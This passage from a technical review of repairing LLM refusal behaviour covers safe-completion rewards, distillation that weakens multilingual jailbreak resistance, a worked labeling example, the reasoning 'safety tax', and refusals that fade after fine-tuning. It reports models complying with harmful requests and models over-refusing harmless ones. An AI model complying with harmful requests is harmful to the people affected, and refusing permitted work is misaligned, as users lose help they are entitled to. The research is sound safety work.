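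In the supervised stage, a model sees the written safety policy and chooses one of three responses: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. The training examples then leave the policy out, so the model has to learn to apply it unprompted. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer earns the reward

r = h × s

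where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A complete but dangerous answer has an s of 0 and earns nothing. A refusal with no useful content has an h near 0 and earns almost nothing either, however safe it is. A safe partial answer with an h of 0.6 earns 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to look for something useful that it can safely provide.

OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training on otherwise matched models, using the same amount of safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. According to OpenAI's automated grader, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, but when it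 failed, its answers tended to be less harmful.

A flat refusal gets the lowest possible score on the automated helpfulness scale, so some of the measured gain follows from the scale itself. The human comparison is better evidence because reviewers used their own judgment. OpenAI doesn't report refusal rates on *XSTest* or OR-Bench, or how many training examples the method needs. The method requires a detailed policy for each kind of harm and reliable graders for both scores, which a developer making a small repair may not have.

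*ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without moving the refusal boundary. This narrower aim may suit a repair better.

### When careful refusals weaken safety

Training a model on a stronger model's answers to teach it nuanced refusals can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller chat models on the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 safety prompts in ten languages. All three then gave more unsafe answers on a separate multilingual test.

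The researchers suspected that the problem came from answers that were close to harmful material, such as discussions of controversial history or careful replies to unsafe role-play. A judge model put 33% of the answers in this group and classed 57% as simple refusals. The table shows the rate of unsafe answers before training, after training on all the answers, and after training on the simple refusals alone.

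| Model | Before training | All answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's small rise after training on all the answers could be due to chance, but the rises for Gemma and Qwen persisted across repeated runs. After training on simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen were safer than they had been originally, while Gemma was still less safe.

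The nuanced answers are a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate them. Removing them also removed the requests they answered and cut the training set by more than two-fifths, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues didn't try removing the same number of examples at random. They also didn't measure over-refusal, so the models trained on simple refusals may have become safer partly by refusing more of everything. Training on either set lowered accuracy on arithmetic word problems by roughly 4 to 9 points.

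These results need not conflict with Kim and Kim's, because the two studies measured different errors when simple refusals helped in one and caused over-refusal in the other. The longer answers also differed. Kim and Kim's reasons explain what is wrong with a request without supplying any of what it asked for, whereas some of o1-mini's answers engage with the dangerous subject. A short reason that names the requested act is therefore the better-supported choice for a small repair, and a developer who wants an explicit refusal can put it after the reason. Partial answers need more care because someone has to check what each one reveals before the model is trained on it.

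## When to stop labeling and how a repair fails

The number of labels a repair will need is hard to predict, so a developer can start with a small batch, test the model, and add examples only where it still fails. But ordinary refusal tests can miss serious problems, such as lost reasoning ability or refusals that disappear after further training.

### A worked example

A hypothetical medical assistant originally complied with 2% of harmful requests and refused 4% of borderline ones. After further training, those rates are 60% and 1%. Before starting the repair, the developer decides to accept at most 4% harmful compliance and 6% over-refusal, so that the results can't influence the limits.

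The developer sets aside 500 harmful and 500 borderline prompts for testing during the work, and another 1,000 of each for a final test. The first training batch has 25 refusal examples and 25 closely matched harmless ones. After each test, the developer doubles the examples on the failing side and retrains from the damaged model.

| Version | Refusal examples | Harmless examples | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | d′ |
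|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 0 | 0 | 60.0% | 1.0% | 2.1 |
| A | 25 | 25 | 13.0% | 3.0% | 3.0 |
| B | 50 | 25 | 4.8% | 5.4% | 3.3 |
| C | 100 | 25 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 3.3 |
| D | 100 | 50 | 2.2% | 6.8% | 3.5 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 2.4% | 4.2% | 3.7 |
| F | 100 | 200 | 2.6% | 3.8% | 3.7 |

Versions A and B comply with too many harmful requests, so the developer adds examples of refusals. Version C fixes that but refuses too many borderline requests, so the developer next adds only harmless examples. Version E meets both limits. Version F doubles the harmless examples again but changes over-refusal by only two prompts, so the developer keeps E.

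Lowering the damaged model's threshold alone to reach 2% harmful compliance would have meant refusing about half of the borderline prompts.

On the final test, version E complies with 2.7% of harmful requests and refuses 4.6% of borderline ones. With the margins of error added, those rates are 3.7% and 5.9%, so the developer accepts the repair. The repair took 200 training examples and 3,000 test prompts, so checking the test prompts could be most of the work.

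### Telling a gain from chance

A simple stopping rule is to keep doubling the batch until the gain is smaller than the test's margin of error. If the model still fails then, more labels of the same kind probably won't help, and the developer should change the choice of requests, the answers or the training settings.

Each comparison should use the same prompts for both versions. Let b be the number of prompts on which the new version does better, w the number on which it does worse, and n the total. The gain is (b − w)/n, with a 95% margin of error of roughly

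1.96 × √(b + w) / n

Between versions D and E, over-refusal fell from 34 prompts to 21. If E answered 16 prompts that D had refused and refused 3 that D had answered, the gain is 2.6 points with a margin of error of 1.7, so it is probably real. If F then newly answered 5 prompts and newly refused 3, its gain of 0.4 points would be well within the margin of 1.1.

For counts this small, the exact form of McNemar's test is more reliable. It calculates the probability that fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as b and w. That probability is about 0.004 for 16 to 3 and 0.73 for 5 to 3.

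A paired test doesn't measure variation between training runs, so close comparisons need several random seeds. Pham and colleagues trained on the most typical clear refusals in each category, with a single run at each dataset size. Attack success was 13.1% with 250 examples, 15.2% with 350 and 8.4% with 500. A developer who stopped labeling after the rise at 350 would have missed the large improvement at 500.

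Following the rule can also lead to too much labeling. When Pham and colleagues spread clear refusals over categories and repeated the runs, increasing the number of examples from 500 to 1,000 reduced attack success by 1.5 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.2. Under the rule, you would double the labels again, even though over-refusal rises as refusals are added. Once a version meets both limits, further labels are optional.

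Developers must choose a version without using the final test set. Suppose six versions all have a true error rate of 4%. On 500 prompts, the lowest measured error rate among them would average about 2.9% if their test errors were independent. Testing every version on the same prompts makes their errors similar and reduces this bias, but doesn't remove it. If a version fails the final test and the developer changes it in response, the next version needs new final prompts.

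### Failures that an average hides

A low average rate of harmful compliance can hide a much higher rate in one category. Version E complied with 12 of 500 harmful requests, or 2.4%. If the test had 50 requests in each of ten categories, all 12 could be in the same category, and the model would have complied with 24% of the requests there.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, repaired models that they had deliberately made unsafe. The repaired models' remaining weaknesses depended mainly on the repair dataset and little on the base model or training method. The more effective of two datasets covered more categories but was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. A developer can test that effect by leaving one category out of the refusal examples and checking whether the model learns to refuse requests in that category anyway.

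Repair can also harm a model that didn't need it. Most of the damaging training had little effect on Gemma-2-9B, and several repair methods then made it less safe. Measuring the damage first would avoid this mistake.

Over-refusal can vary just as much from one test to another. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to reason about safety before answering.

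| Harmless test prompts refused | *XSTest* | OKTest | *FalseReject* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| Safety training without borderline examples | 42% | 36% | 65% |
| Safety training with borderline examples | 10% | 18% | 39% |

The model's borderline training examples came from *FalseReject*, yet it still refused 39% of that collection's test prompts. It refused *XSTest* prompts at about a quarter of that rate, so a developer who tested only on *XSTest* would have underestimated the overrefusal. The test set should therefore also cover the product's own requests and tasks.

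### Lost skills and reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and safety training can damage this ability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models for five passes on 1,000 refusals. One dataset paired every harmful question with the same short reasoning and a direct refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contained longer reasoning about each request. The table shows harmful answers and accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

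| Model | Harmful: before | Stock refusals | Reasoned refusals | GPQA: before | Stock refusals | Reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% |

Training on stock refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it cut s1.1-32B's average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. That is below the 40.8% scored by the model s1.1-32B was built from, which had no reasoning training. Training on reasoned refusals reduced accuracy less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer.

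The identical short reasoning may have trained the models to stop reasoning early on other questions too, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this. They also used no harmless examples and tested only one dataset size. A repair with 50 refusals and some reasoning problems might harm reasoning much less.

The DeepSeek model lost only one point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers. *ThinkSafe* (2026) takes this idea further by training a model on data it wrote itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes another option: freezing the weights most important for reasoning.

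Sun and colleagues train on safety and reasoning problems together. When the two gradients conflict, they reverse SafeGrad's correction so that it protects reasoning instead of safety. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8% on five skill tests, compared with 65.5% before safety training and 61.5% after training with STAR-1, an earlier method.

The paper says the method effectively eliminates the loss of reasoning ability, but the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The proof rules out only the first-order loss from each update, so larger steps can still do harm. The method also used 2,000 training examples and a separate model to grade answers, far more than a small repair would use.

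Skill tests also help interpret safety scores. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models whose answers were too incoherent to judge reliably for safety.

Too many training passes can make a model less selective about what it refuses. In López-Ávila and colleagues' political experiment, Qwen3-8B refused far more of the harmless requests after twelve passes than after four, although the two runs also used different data.

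A developer can save a copy of the model after each pass through the data and keep the earliest one that meets both limits. Doubling the number of examples without changing the number of passes also doubles the amount of training. If the results improve, the developer can repeat the run with half as many passes to see whether the new examples or the extra training produced the gain.

### When the damage returns

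A repaired model may lose its refusals again the next time someone trains it. The closest evidence on training with harmless data comes from *When Safety Routing Breaks*, which gave undamaged models extra refusal training and then trained them on Alpaca. The table shows harmful compliance for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
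|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The version with 256 extra refusals started out safer than the original but ended up less safe in all three cases. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples caused the same reversal in Qwen2.5-7B, but LoRA on the same examples did not. A perfect score immediately after a repair is therefore poor evidence that the repair will last. LoRA gave much better protection than full fine-tuning at 100 examples, but much of that protection was gone by 5,000.

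The researchers attribute this fragility to a change late in the network. When they replaced a damaged model's final-layer activation with the undamaged model's, 97% of the original preference for refusal returned. This is weaker evidence for a late change than it seems, because almost no computation remains after the final layer, so copying its activation would reproduce most of the undamaged model's output wherever the damage was.

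Zhang, Li and colleagues put models through repeated rounds of damage and repair. The models lost some general ability, and both damaging and repairing them became harder over time. However, the damaging rounds all used harmful data, and neither study trained a repaired model on new harmless data. A developer should therefore test this on a copy of the model before relying on the repair. If refusal weakens, the developer can add the repair examples to the next training mix.

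*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes elasticity, one theory of why refusals fade. The theory predicts that further training pulls a model back toward its pretrained behavior, because there is far more pretraining data than alignment data. If so, further training would easily undo a small repair.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead built alignment into pretraining. The resulting behavior survived later training on multiple-choice questions and Python code, and that experiment showed no sign of elasticity. The result concerns alignment in general, so it may not apply to refusal.

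*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) suggests that stock refusals are easy to learn but also easy to overwrite, because they vary little and depend only weakly on the request. Refusals that name the requested act might last longer, but that needs testing.

### The fourth-power theory

The fourth-power law that Springer and colleagues propose for safety loss early in harmless training comes from the path of the weights. If θ(t) is the model's weights at time t and g is the gradient of the new task's loss, then

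θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½ t² (∇g) g

The first term is the initial direction of training, and the second is the bend that the loss's curvature adds.

The theory's three main conditions are that safety depends mostly on a few directions in weight space, that g has almost no component along them, and that (∇g)g has a substantial one. The original model must also be at the minimum of its safety loss, so that the loss rises with the square of the drift, which grows as t². Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16.

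A repaired model may not start at that minimum, particularly if the developer stopped the repair as soon as the model passed. Its safety loss could then rise in proportion to t, which is faster at first. Even for a model at the minimum, the loss grows with t² if the new task's gradient overlaps the sensitive directions from the start.

Springer and colleagues found experimental support for parts of the theory. Safety sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. A score for how far the weights had moved along those directions mostly distinguished harmful from harmless datasets after full fine-tuning, but not after LoRA fine-tuning. The team didn't measure how safety loss grew over time.

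If damage grew with the fourth power of the number of training steps, about 1/4,000 of it would occur in the first 25 of 200 steps, but Cao and colleagues measured two-fifths. This mismatch doesn't refute the theory, which covers only early training and concerns probabilities rather than compliance rates.

### Using curvature in a repair

Curvature can also help a repair avoid damaging useful skills. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, make harmful text less probable while limiting the increase in loss on the model's ordinary task. Their basic update is

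Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm

where L_harm is the loss on harmful text and H is the curvature of the task loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the step in directions where a small change would hurt the task. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the harmful-text gradient is (1, 1). The update becomes (0.01, 1). Compared with a plain step of (1, 1), it achieves about half of the intended effect at a hundredth of the cost to the task.

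Computing H exactly is impractical for a large model, so Bach and colleagues approximated its inverse for the LoRA weights from a few trial steps. They used 50 harmful prompts to choose the direction of the repair, and another 256 harmful prompts and several hundred task examples to estimate the curvature. Each of three rounds took about seven minutes on one H100 processor.

After LoRA fine-tuning on general instructions, the curvature method reduced the rate of harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 24.7% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. Simply raising the loss on harmful text left Llama's rate at 24.5% and badly damaged its performance on other tests. The curvature method was less effective after full fine-tuning, reducing Llama's rate from 42.0% to 10.5%.

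Bach and colleagues report no over-refusal test. They found that the repaired Qwen model stayed safe under larger random weight changes than models treated with other methods. This doesn't establish that the repair would survive further training, because training doesn't move the weights at random.

The method calculates curvature at the damaged model, so it doesn't need the original. A developer with a clean copy could also use the original's safety curvature to decide which changes to undo. Suppose that, along one direction, the original weight is θ₀ and the damaged one is θ₁. If moving away from θ₀ costs ½f(θ − θ₀)² in safety and moving away from θ₁ costs ½h(θ − θ₁)² in task performance, the total cost is lowest at

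θ = (fθ₀ + hθ₁) / (f + h)

If safety is nine times as sensitive as the task (f = 9h), the weight moves nine-tenths of the way back to its original value, but it moves only a tenth of the way if the task is nine times as sensitive as safety.

Estimating f could take relatively few examples. Springer and colleagues used 100 safe answers to estimate safety curvature, though only in a compressed form. Bach and colleagues didn't test this version of the repair. It would tend to bring back the original model's needless refusals, because it treats that model's behavior as the target.
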